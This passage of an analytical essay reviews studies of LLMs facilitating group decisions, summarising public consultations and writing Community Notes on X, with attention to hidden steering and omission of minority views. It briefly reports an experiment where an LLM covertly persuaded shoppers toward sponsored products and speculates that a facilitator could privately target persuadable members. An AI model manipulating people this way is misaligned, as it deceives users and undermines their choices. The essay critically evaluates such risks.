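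The Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations, received a smaller share under both facilitators. The average share in a three-charity round is always a third, so a fall of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of a typical share. If every round had counted equally, the two falls together would have cost the fund only about $65, compared with the $712 it received from Study 2. In a $10 million budget, a 5.5-point shift would move $550,000.

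### How a summary can become an anchor

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators changed allocations by repeating members' proposals. When a neutral-looking facilitator restates a number that the group might have ignored, the number becomes more prominent and members start to negotiate around it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Suppose Rosa and Sam each want to give a women's fund 40 per cent, and Tariq suggests 10. Without a facilitator, Rosa and Sam would probably notice that they agree and ask Tariq to raise his figure, and the group might settle on 35. Instead, the facilitator writes: "So far we have 40 and 10 for the women's fund. Is there a figure in between that could work?" Sam offers 25, the midpoint of those two figures, and the others accept. The summary is accurate, but it leaves out that two of the three people wanted 40. The average of all three proposals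 is 30. The real summariser's instructions included a sample reply that proposed looking for a midpoint or blended approach.

In a similar published transcript, a Study 1 group was dividing money between two animal charities and a housing charity for orphans. One member had chosen 40/40/20, and another had chosen 50/50/0 but was willing to change. The facilitator repeated both splits. After the first member offered to move, it proposed 50/50/0 and asked each person to confirm. Within three minutes, the orphans' charity had lost its whole share. But the facilitator had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for giving that charity a small share, and the members seemed delighted with the result, so they may well have reached it unaided.

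In another transcript, GPT-5 mini offered three splits before anyone had named a figure, then kept averaging the replies. One member wanted to give a rainforest charity 20 per cent. In an error a spreadsheet would not have made, the facilitator counted this as 40 and announced an average of 21 per cent for the charity instead of 14. The discussion ended four seconds later.

### How strong is the evidence of steering?

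Parisi and colleagues planned their sample size around consensus and describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, Study 2 allowed 18 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one of these would appear significant by chance alone. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 for the women's fund, low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for all 18.

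That probability depends on whether the test counted groups or people as independent observations. Each group discussed the fund only once, so there were about 75 groups in each condition. Three people who have just agreed on a number are closer to one observation than to three. With 75 groups per condition, a gap of 3.8 points would be this significant only if the groups' allocations to the fund had a standard deviation of about 7 points or less. That seems low when some groups gave a charity nothing and others gave it half. If the test counted people, the evidence is weaker than that probability suggests.

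The two falls in the fund's share aren't independent evidence either, because the researchers measured both against the same unfacilitated discussions. If those groups gave the fund an unusually large share, both facilitators would appear to have reduced it. The paper also reports that Gemini raised allocations to an animal welfare charity in Study 1, but that study had no unfacilitated groups, so the comparison relies on participants from Study 2.

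The anchoring explanation is based on a reading of transcripts, and some of the results fit it poorly. If restating numbers caused the shift, the summariser should have had a larger effect than the troubleshooter. Instead, the troubleshooter had the larger effect, although it wrote a third fewer words and mostly asked questions. The difference may be noise, but it does not support the explanation. Anchors can also pull allocations up as easily as down, so they would produce a consistent fall only if most outlying proposals for the fund were low. This is possible, since in one unfacilitated group a member who found the women's charity "too vague" wanted to give it nothing, and the others negotiated a share of 20 per cent.

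The troubleshooter may have changed minds in a more respectable way, by asking people to justify their choices. Its most common diagnosis, recorded 636 times, was that a group had agreed too early or without giving reasons. If many members supported the women's fund but only weakly, having to justify that choice could have reduced their support. The facilitator would still have caused the change, but some members might have endorsed it on reflection. The experiments had no human facilitator for comparison, so we can't tell whether a person asking the same questions would have had the same effect.

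The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's headline. A facilitator can probably move money between options while agreement and satisfaction scores stay about the same, so an operator who monitors only those scores would miss the shift. The size of the effect is uncertain and its cause is unproven. A repeat experiment could name the women's fund in advance as the outcome to test, treat each group as one observation, and bar one of the facilitators from repeating figures.

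### Feeling included and taking part

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many wrote that it made the discussion more inclusive. Inclusiveness came up 90 times among those who preferred the summariser and 106 times among those who preferred the troubleshooter. People who chose the unfacilitated round did not mention inclusiveness, and said instead that their group had agreed anyway or that the AI interrupted them.

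The other measures show no such gain. The troubleshooter tried to bring in quieter members 251 times across 225 discussions, but turns were shared about as unequally as in rounds without a facilitator. Members wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, and the summariser wrote more words than all three members combined. Parisi and colleagues call this gap an "illusion of inclusion".

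The illusion of inclusion appears only in the reasons people gave for their preference at the end. When participants rated how heard they had felt after each round, they rated facilitated discussions no higher than unfacilitated ones. The paper also links steering to greater trust in the process, but its questionnaire did not ask about trust, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. Counting turns has limits too, since the variance does not capture what a quiet member gains by speaking once and being taken seriously.

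People who cared more about how the money was allocated were less likely to prefer the unfacilitated round, with a moderate correlation of −0.32. If this holds elsewhere, groups will be most eager to bring in a facilitator when the outcome matters most to them.

### Longer discussions and a human comparison

Microsoft researchers had already compared an AI facilitator with a human one in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. This was a hidden profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling what they know. The best city had six more advantages than disadvantages, while its nearest rival had two more. But each member saw only some of the facts, and those facts made the rival look better.

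Groups with an LLM facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the LLM-facilitated groups, compared with 47 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 39 per cent of those with none. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so professionals might have done better.

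The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The best city won in 23 per cent of the groups with an AI facilitator, 30 per cent with a human and 31 per cent with none, and these differences were not statistically significant. Both experiments found that facilitation changed the discussion without improving the main result. They differ on inclusion, perhaps because Alsobay and colleagues counted new facts instead of turns. Their facilitator addressed a member directly in 68 per cent of its messages, which some participants found helpful and others uncomfortable.

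A more recent experiment did find better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in another hidden profile task. In the facilitated groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast, without knowing which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of the facilitated groups, compared with 32.6 per cent of the unfacilitated ones.

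The task may explain much of the difference. In the Microsoft experiment, everyone started out leaning toward the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so there was no existing majority to join. The measure also mixes accuracy with agreement, because it counted only unanimous correct votes, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. Some of the gain may have come from groups in which two members already had the right answer and the third joined them. As in the charity experiments, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one.

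Córdova and colleagues also tested a version in which the LLM messaged each member privately. In both the private and public versions, 26 of 46 groups were correct, but participants liked the private version less. Some complained that the others were receiving different messages. Their concern was reasonable, because a member who can't see what the facilitator tells the others has no way to know whether it is treating everyone alike.

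A facilitator can also widen a discussion by adding material. ArgumentBot looks for arguments a group has missed and asks whether its members have considered them. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested it in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, and found that it broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. Two of the researchers wrote the explanations that accompanied the arguments. Whoever prepares such material has some control over which omissions the bot corrects.

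If anchoring is the problem, facilitators could avoid repeating numbers. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the charity experiments, describes an LLM that arrived at a similar rule. The LLM studied transcripts and participants' feedback, then wrote and revised 53 rules for facilitating discussions. These favour a single focused question over numerical templates that could anchor the group. In live discussions, the resulting facilitator wrote 29 per cent fewer words than earlier ones with hand-written instructions, and participants reported less friction. But the old and new facilitators worked with different participants at different times, and every group had a facilitator. The comparison therefore can't show whether asking questions steers groups less than repeating numbers does.

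### When the operator prefers an outcome

None of these facilitators was told to favour a particular option. The nearest evidence comes from one-to-one conversations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment with 2,012 shoppers, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored product when an LLM tried to persuade them to buy one. Only about 18 per cent detected the bias, and fewer than 10 per cent did when the LLM was told to be subtle.

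A group has an advantage over a lone shopper because a member who notices the bias can warn the others. If each of three members independently had a 9.5 per cent chance of noticing it, at least one would notice it in about 26 per cent of groups. That person would still have to convince the rest, and a facilitator that messaged members privately could send biased messages only to those it predicted it could persuade.

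## AI summaries of mass public consultations

People who answer a public consultation write separately, and most see only the final report, so they can rarely warn each other of bias as members of a group chat can. The officials who decide the policy may see little more. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). If an early step of the analysis drops an objection, an official who reads only the summary will not learn of it.

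### From comments to a report

A team summarizing thousands of comments collects them, groups similar ones, names the themes, counts the comments under each, and writes a report. AI can now do most of this work, but at every step people still make choices that affect the outcome.

At the collecting stage, the organisers choose the questions and decide which replies count. In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about smoking and youth vaping, and received 118,756 responses. It excluded 90,835 of them (76 per cent) as the work of bots, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), which describes a study in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Nearly all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting them would have put opposition at about three-quarters of the total or more, whatever the other 27,921 respondents thought.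 The exclusion was probably right, since almost all the suspect responses answered only three questions and none contained any free text. But the researchers could not verify the department's classification or find out who had sent the responses. They believe this was the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation, as Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*.

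The way a team groups comments into themes can change which concern ranks first, even if it counts every comment correctly. Suppose a council proposes a parking charge. Five hundred people say it would hurt shops, 300 say it would hurt carers who visit relatives every day, and 600 welcome cleaner air. If the team puts shops and carers under one theme, "cost", that theme leads by 800 to 600. If it keeps them separate, clean air leads.

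The write-up involves further choices, such as whether to publish numbers and which themes deserve a paragraph. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, used AI in four ways to analyse 63 United Nations documents and found no technical criterion for choosing among the four. Somebody has to choose by weighing speed, cost, depth and oversight, and the choice affects what evidence the government sees.

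Polis, an open-source platform that predates today's LLMs, leaves more of the sorting to participants. People vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and can add their own. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows which statements divide the groups and which win support in all of them, an idea related to bridging. More than 18,000 people took part in a national Polis consultation in Finland in 2024, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. No model has to interpret what a voter meant, so a mistaken label can't put anyone in the wrong group. But votes don't record people's reasons, and the organisers write the first statements.

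### Consult in Scotland

The UK government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) built Consult, a tool that uses LLMs to analyse written answers. The Scottish Government used it for a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

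For each question, Consult drafted a long list of themes from all the answers and condensed it into a shorter one. Four Scottish officials then revised the shorter list over several rounds. For example, they split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they knew what decisions the analysis had to inform. An LLM then labelled each answer with the themes it contained. Six officials checked the labels on every answer and corrected those they disagreed with.

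Makinson and colleagues, who built the tool, compared the labels before and after these corrections using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (labels that both chose) / (Consult's labels + officials' labels)

If Consult finds themes A and B in an answer and an official finds A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1.

Consult's average score was 0.76, and the officials changed nothing in 60 per cent of answers. Consult seems almost as consistent as a second human reviewer, since two reviewers in an earlier evaluation scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62 per cent of the time. But the score probably overstates how well Consult performs, because the Scottish officials saw its labels before choosing their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer. People working quickly tend to leave a plausible label alone. A fairer test would use reviewers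 who couldn't see the AI's labels.

Makinson and colleagues' figures are less reassuring than their conclusion that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. In the question they use as an illustration, Consult found theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times. After the corrections, B ranked above A, with 329 mentions to 250. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

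Consult also did worse on rarer themes, which an average across answers does not show. The published counts for the same question imply that it found 83 per cent of the mentions of the three most common themes, but 69 per cent of the mentions of the other seven. For the rarest theme, it found five of the ten answers that the officials thought contained it. These are small numbers from one question, but they suggest that Consult is more likely to miss people who raise an unusual concern.

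The final list of themes left out some concerns. Consult applied the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Some of the officials' uses were mistakes or marked a negative tone, but others marked real gaps in the list. When the officials looked again, they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of these cases, and said they should have trusted it more. An auditor could find such omissions by comparing the two lists.

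For a review of the water sector, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for around £240. It agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time, according to Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money*. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to find a match, whereas the groups had one. A third expert group with independent 55 per cent chances of matching each of the others would match at least one of them about 80 per cent of the time. The result therefore suggests that Consult is about as reliable as another group of experts.

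### How well summaries cover unusual opinions

Consult at least produces a count for every theme, but when an LLM writes a summary in prose, readers can't easily tell which comments it has left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring such omissions.

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States for each of ten questions, such as whether to accept more refugees and how to change tipping. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of the resulting 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

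The researchers then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used it to score summaries written by 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' overall average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To find unusual opinions, the researchers converted each opinion into an embedding and looked for those farthest from their neighbours on the same side of the question or the same topic. Across the ten questions, summaries represented these opinions less well than the rest by an average of 0.036, or about 0.3 points on the original five-point scale. For groups of opinions picked at random, the gap was 0.001. The gap for unusual opinions is small, but all 18 models showed a similar one, so switching models would not remove it.

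In a test with 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, people who believed that most of the country disagreed with them also fared worse. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The people who believed this were mostly not the ones with statistically unusual opinions, because some people overestimated how rare their view was and others underestimated it.

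A lower score can be fair, because a short summary has to give less room to something one person said, such as the opinion from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, than to something 200 people said. But officials also hold consultations to learn things they don't know. One engineer's comment about a flaw in a bridge design may matter more than 200 comments from people who like its colour. Whether a summary is neutral depends on whether neutrality means giving each view space in proportion to how many people hold it or mentioning every relevant point.

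The measurement also has a weakness, because the scores came from DeliberationJudge instead of the people who held these opinions. The random groups rule out an effect of group size, but the judge could still be giving low scores to any unusual opinion, even when the summary mentions it.

The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its test found no meaningful effect. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and checked whether the summaries covered comments in some positions better than others. Coverage scores went up and down with no consistent pattern.

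### Using AI to check AI

Reading thousands of comments to check a summary takes a long time, so operators will be tempted to ask another LLM to do it. In the DeliberationBank study, general-purpose LLMs did the same rating task as the human participants. The correlation between the LLMs' ratings and people's did not exceed 0.4 on any of the four qualities. A correlation of 0.4 means the LLM's ratings account for only about 16 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

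DeliberationJudge did better, with an average correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model. It was also more than 200 times as fast as most of the LLMs. But on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A much larger model, GPT-4.1, did no better on them after the same training. This limits the usefulness of a trained judge, since most consultations are about something new. A department could collect new ratings for its own question, but that would already involve asking people directly what they thought of the summary.

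It is hard to say how far 0.48 falls short of what is possible, because there is no figure for human agreement to compare it with. Each rating came from one person, and nobody else can say exactly how well a summary represents that person's view. The LLMs date from 2025, and newer ones may be better judges. Still, a high score from an AI judge is weak evidence that the people who wrote the comments would say the summary represents their views.

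AI checks can work better when the task is narrower. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used an LLM only to extract what a summary attributed to a named speaker. Three people checked 30 of these extractions and judged 96 per cent of them accurate. A second program then measured how similar in meaning each extraction was to the original speech. The LLM did not judge whether the summary was fair, and a person could repeat any of its steps.

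Checking a summary speaker by speaker also catches errors that standard measures miss. In a toy debate about doughnuts, a fair paraphrase scored lower on two of these measures than both a summary that swapped two speakers' positions and one that left a speaker out.

### Speeches lost in the middle

Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches. Five LLMs summarised each debate in several ways. In the simplest approach, the model read the whole debate at once. In hierarchical summarising, it first summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. In the two-level version, it then combined the summaries under each heading across speeches, before merging the results into a final text.

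When the models read everything at once, they tended to neglect speakers in the middle. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this bias.

The benefit of the two-level method can be calculated from the study's published regression. The table shows the predicted similarity between a speech and what the summary says about it, with higher figures meaning better coverage.

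| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-level | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, all at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, two-level | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3, all at once | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3, two-level | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the coverage gap between the first and middle speakers falls from 0.28 to 0.12, partly because the model covers the first speaker less well. With Gemma 3, coverage becomes almost even but remains poor for everyone, so a very bad summary would pass a test that measured only equality.

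These results seem to conflict with DeliberationBank, where order made no difference, probably because the two studies measured different things. If 50 people make the same complaint about tariffs, a model can skip most of them and still cover the complaint. But omitting a member of parliament from a summary is a loss to that member even if a colleague made the same point. Order should therefore matter most when a consultation response is unique or when readers need to know who said what.

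Other gaps persisted under the hierarchical method. Summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with less text online, even when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some meaning, and the similarity measure may work less well in these languages. Most models covered left-of-centre parties more fully, mainly by leaving out less of what their members said. With Phi-4, this difference became visible only after the hierarchical method reduced the order effect, because the simple summaries had omitted so many speakers from every party.

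A consultation team could shuffle the comments before summarising them. The day people replied would then no longer systematically affect whether the model left them out, but it would still leave out just as many people. Labelling each comment separately is safer because no comment sits in the middle of a long list, where the model could overlook it.

### Whom the summary serves

Without AI summaries, officials rarely read every comment with care. Analysis by hand can cost up to £100,000 per consultation and take months, according to the UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The OECD reports that 30,000 responses typically take 25 analysts three months. Teams working by hand often draw up their themes from a sample, so the themes may leave out rare concerns. In 2019 the French government used AI to analyse the 1.9 million online submissions to its national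 debate, most of which would probably have gone unread otherwise.

Speed also helps respondents if it means officials see their comments before deciding. According to *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026), the UK's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year and has its own tool that cuts the analysis from months to hours.

The OECD's figures come from a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, which it produced with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and published in July 2026. The study examines 50 cases from 22 countries. Tools that analyse comments are among the three most common uses, along with translation and virtual assistants. But 32 of the 50 cases were pilots or one-off projects, and the sample came from desk research, so it can't show how common these tools are or how often they fail.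 The chapter *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that AI can silence minority views and that officials may trust its output too readily. It also counts failing to use AI as a risk, because without it some governments may consult fewer people or none at all.

The body that commissions a summary usually chooses the question, the tool and what to do with the answers. It and the respondents both want an accurate account, but their interests are not identical. A ministry that has already settled on a policy can limit its questions to how to carry it out, and even a perfect summary will then contain few objections to the policy itself. The same imbalance affects Consult's F1 score, which treats the officials' labels as correct. The score therefore measures how well the tool reproduces an official's reading of a comment, which might differ from the commenter's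 own.

Governments need not consult the public more often just because analysis is cheaper. In September 2026 the UK's Chancellor announced plans to repeal many legal duties to consult, according to Consultation Guru's *Do we REALLY want a 'Minister for Not Listening'?* (2026). Fewer than one in three people in an OECD survey thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, and better summaries won't raise that share if officials ignore them.

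The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every answer, though they were wary of trusting the output with no human checks. Stopping may save less time than it seems. In Scotland, 77 per cent of checks took less than a minute. If each check took a full minute, ten people could review 100,000 answers in a little over a month, which is far less work than analysing them by hand. A team without the resources for this could check a random sample and every answer labelled with a rare theme, where errors do the most damage.

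Outsiders can inspect some of these systems. Consult's code is open source, and the Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since 2022, as the OECD's *What can governments do?* describes. But neither shows whether a particular summary left something out. Respondents could help check this. Dembrane, a tool for recording and analysing group discussions, can analyse a discussion while participants are still in the room, so that they can challenge the results, according to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026). A government could do something similar online by sending a random sample of respondents the draft report and asking whether it includes their main point. Most could answer in a few minutes, and those with unusual opinions would be the most useful to ask.

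## Community Notes: AI and the attention of volunteer raters

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, depends on unpaid volunteers, whereas a government that receives 50,000 consultation responses can pay people to read more of them. Volunteers write short notes, most with a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This method is called bridging, and Community Notes is its best-known use. The programme began in 2021, when X was still Twitter. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced versions of it.

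*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared on a post. But X published only 8.3 per cent of the notes that volunteers submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Most of the others stayed undecided because they attracted too few ratings or too little agreement.

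Ratings are therefore scarce, and since September 2025 AI systems have been writing notes that compete for them. The largest belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind X. It picks posts, writes notes about them and deletes the notes that do poorly early on, so it strongly influences what the volunteers look at, even though it never rates notes.

### How ratings become a decision

A rater can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The scoring algorithm treats each rating as roughly the sum of four parts:

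r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- r is the rating that rater u gives to note n.
- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- i_n is the helpfulness of the note once the model has accounted for everything else.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the slant of the note, both on the same scale. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

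The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once, without data on how anyone votes in elections. "Viewpoint" is therefore the single scale that best explains which raters agree with each other. On X, this scale closely matches the political left and right. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if its i_n is above 0.4 and its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 16 people rate two notes. Twelve are in one camp, with a viewpoint of 1, and four are in the other, with a viewpoint of −1. They are all equally generous, so i_u is 0 for each of them. The value of μ is 0.17, which Truong and colleagues obtained from X's full dataset.

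| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the larger camp | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the smaller camp | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Slant, f_n | 0.50 | 0 |
| Result | Not published | Published |

For note A, the larger camp's average rating of 1 requires 0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1, and the smaller camp's average of 0 requires 0.17 + i_n − f_n = 0. Solving the two equations gives i_n = 0.33 and f_n = 0.5, so the note fails both tests. For note B, both camps average 0.75, so the slant is 0 and all of the approval above 0.17 counts as helpfulness. A simple majority vote would treat the two notes alike.

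This example leaves out a penalty on notes with few ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that the algorithm adds up the part of each rating that is due to helpfulness, then divides the sum by the number of ratings plus a constant. If that constant were 5 and the helpfulness part averaged 0.58, a note would score 0.29 with five ratings and 0.53 with 50. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can publish it and about five before X can reject it. In June 2026, 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings.

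X also holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side. Purnell (2026) points out in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that X does not reject these notes, because raters from the other side may still come to support them.

### Feeds and quotas

Anyone can run an AI writer on X once it passes an entry test based on 50 trial notes. Nearly all the links in those notes must work, almost none of the text may be abusive, and enough of the notes must address the post's claim without adding opinion.

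Human volunteers can write about any post, but AI writers have to choose from four feeds. A post enters the largest feed when users show some doubt about it, for example by replying "@grok is this true?" to summon X's chatbot. It moves into smaller feeds as more people explicitly ask for a note. Miller and colleagues published these figures for June 2026:

| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of a post | Share of all posts with a successful human note that appear in the feed |
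|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

The small feed contains the posts that most obviously need a note, but it delivers them late. The XXL feed is faster and includes far more posts, though most of them will never get a note. Only writers with a good record may use the larger feeds.

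A good record also raises the number of notes a writer may submit. The quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes published − notes rejected) / all notes submitted

A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent is allowed 50 notes a day, one with 15 per cent is allowed 200, and one with 20 per cent is allowed the maximum of 500. Suppose a writer has a 20 per cent hit rate with celebrity rumours, then starts to write as many notes about a border dispute, where its hit rate is only 10 per cent. Its overall rate falls to 15 per cent and its quota falls from 500 notes a day to 200. The calculation can ignore undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so choosing a post that nobody sees has little effect on a writer's quota. The quota suffers more when many people read a note and cannot agree on it, which happens most often with contested subjects.

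### How the Community Writer works

SpaceXAI calls its own system the Community Writer. Its Notable Post Model first picks posts by predicting whether each will end up with a published note from any writer, based on the post's text, the author's history, and counts of views, likes and replies. Two versions of Grok, the company's LLM, then research the post and draft notes if they find something to correct. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, for instance because the image in the cited source does not match the one in the post.

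Once a note is up for rating, a Deletion Model checks its ratings every minute. The model can delete the note after three or four ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail. The confidence threshold is lower after five ratings.

Over 28 days in June 2026, the XXL feed supplied 682,889 posts. The picking model kept 116,649 of them, and the writing models drafted notes for 76,787. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and X published its notes on 946 of these. Across all feeds, it wrote 41 per cent of the notes that volunteers could rate on X and 52 per cent of those that X published, while receiving 22 per cent of the ratings. It therefore had nearly four times as many notes published per rating as all other writers combined.

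Purnell found a similar advantage for AI writers in general between September 2025 and March 2026. AI writers used 304 ratings for each published note, while human writers used 908.

An AI writer can improve this ratio by writing better notes, by choosing posts on which people agree easily, or by deleting a poorly rated note before more volunteers rate it. Better notes benefit everyone who reads them, but the other two methods also change which notes volunteers get a chance to approve.

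### What notes per rating leaves out

One of the Community Writer's stated design goals is to show as many helpful notes as possible for the number of ratings they require, which respects the volunteers' time. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29 per cent of the ratings given to its notes go to notes that X publishes, compared with 17 per cent for notes by the best human writers. They expect volunteers who see results to keep rating.

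Concentrating ratings should also make the decisions more accurate. In one of Truong and colleagues' simulations, each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm left only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished. When the researchers copied the sparse pattern of ratings on X, where a typical rater sees under 1 per cent of the notes, the algorithm left 30 to 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished even under favourable conditions. The simulations differed in other settings too, but a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the gap.

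But this objective gives every published note the same value. Suppose volunteers have 1,000 ratings to give. Notes about doctored celebrity photos take 15 ratings each and half are published, so the ratings yield 33 published notes. Notes about an election claim take 60 ratings each and a fifth are published, which yields three. A system that maximises published notes per rating will choose the photos, even if a correction about the election is worth five times as much to readers.

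The picking model discards some worthwhile posts. The XXL feed contains 73.4 per cent of the posts on which a human note succeeded, and filtering reduces that share to 55.8 per cent. This is still impressive, since the filter discards 83 per cent of the feed but keeps about three-quarters of those in the feed on which people managed to agree. Some of the discarded posts are considered again in the smaller feeds, where the filter is looser. In the XL feed, 64.9 per cent of the posts with a successful human note remain after filtering. But the median post there is almost nine hours old, which is late for a claim that is already spreading.

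These percentages cover only posts on which a human writer succeeded. If the picking model drops a post and no volunteer writes about it, the post does not count as a loss. The Habermas Machine's logs had the same gap, since they could not show a compromise it never drafted.

AI writers could easily neglect politics. In Purnell's data, X published 15.8 per cent of AI notes on political subjects and 22.2 per cent of those on celebrities and entertainment, so favouring celebrities would help an AI writer keep its publication rate up. Yet X published only 5.7 per cent of human writers' political notes. AI writers may therefore increase the number of political corrections while still writing fewer than readers would want. The gap is clearer for cryptocurrency scams, which human volunteers flag often and AI writers rarely address.

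A note needs about ten ratings, so the model that picks posts is designed to drop those that too few people will see. This is sensible for trivial posts, but a false rumour about a local water supply could matter a great deal to the few hundred people who read it.

The model could also reinforce its own past selections. It learns to select posts similar to those that earned a published note in the past. If writers avoid a subject, few posts about it earn published notes, and the next version of the model becomes less likely to select them. The training data also includes successful human notes, which should slow this down, but they will have less effect as AI notes take a larger share.

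In Collaborative Notes, an experiment that X introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) and found that human feedback made them more helpful. X still published them less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part. The experiment looks like a poor use of volunteers' time when judged by published notes per rating, but most of its notes were on posts that had attracted no other note.

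### Deleting a note after a few ratings

Deleting a note early makes sense when it is plainly wrong, because volunteers can see notes before X publishes them and can share screenshots. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in 2025 a mistaken note about a protest video spread through screenshots before volunteers had finished rating it, and led to accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC. Deleting such a note within minutes would not remove screenshots already taken, but fewer people would have time to take one.

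The risk is to notes that raters are slow to agree on. Half of the notes that reached a verdict in Purnell's data did so within about six hours, but a tenth took nearly two days or longer. The first people to rate a slow note may differ from those who rate it later.

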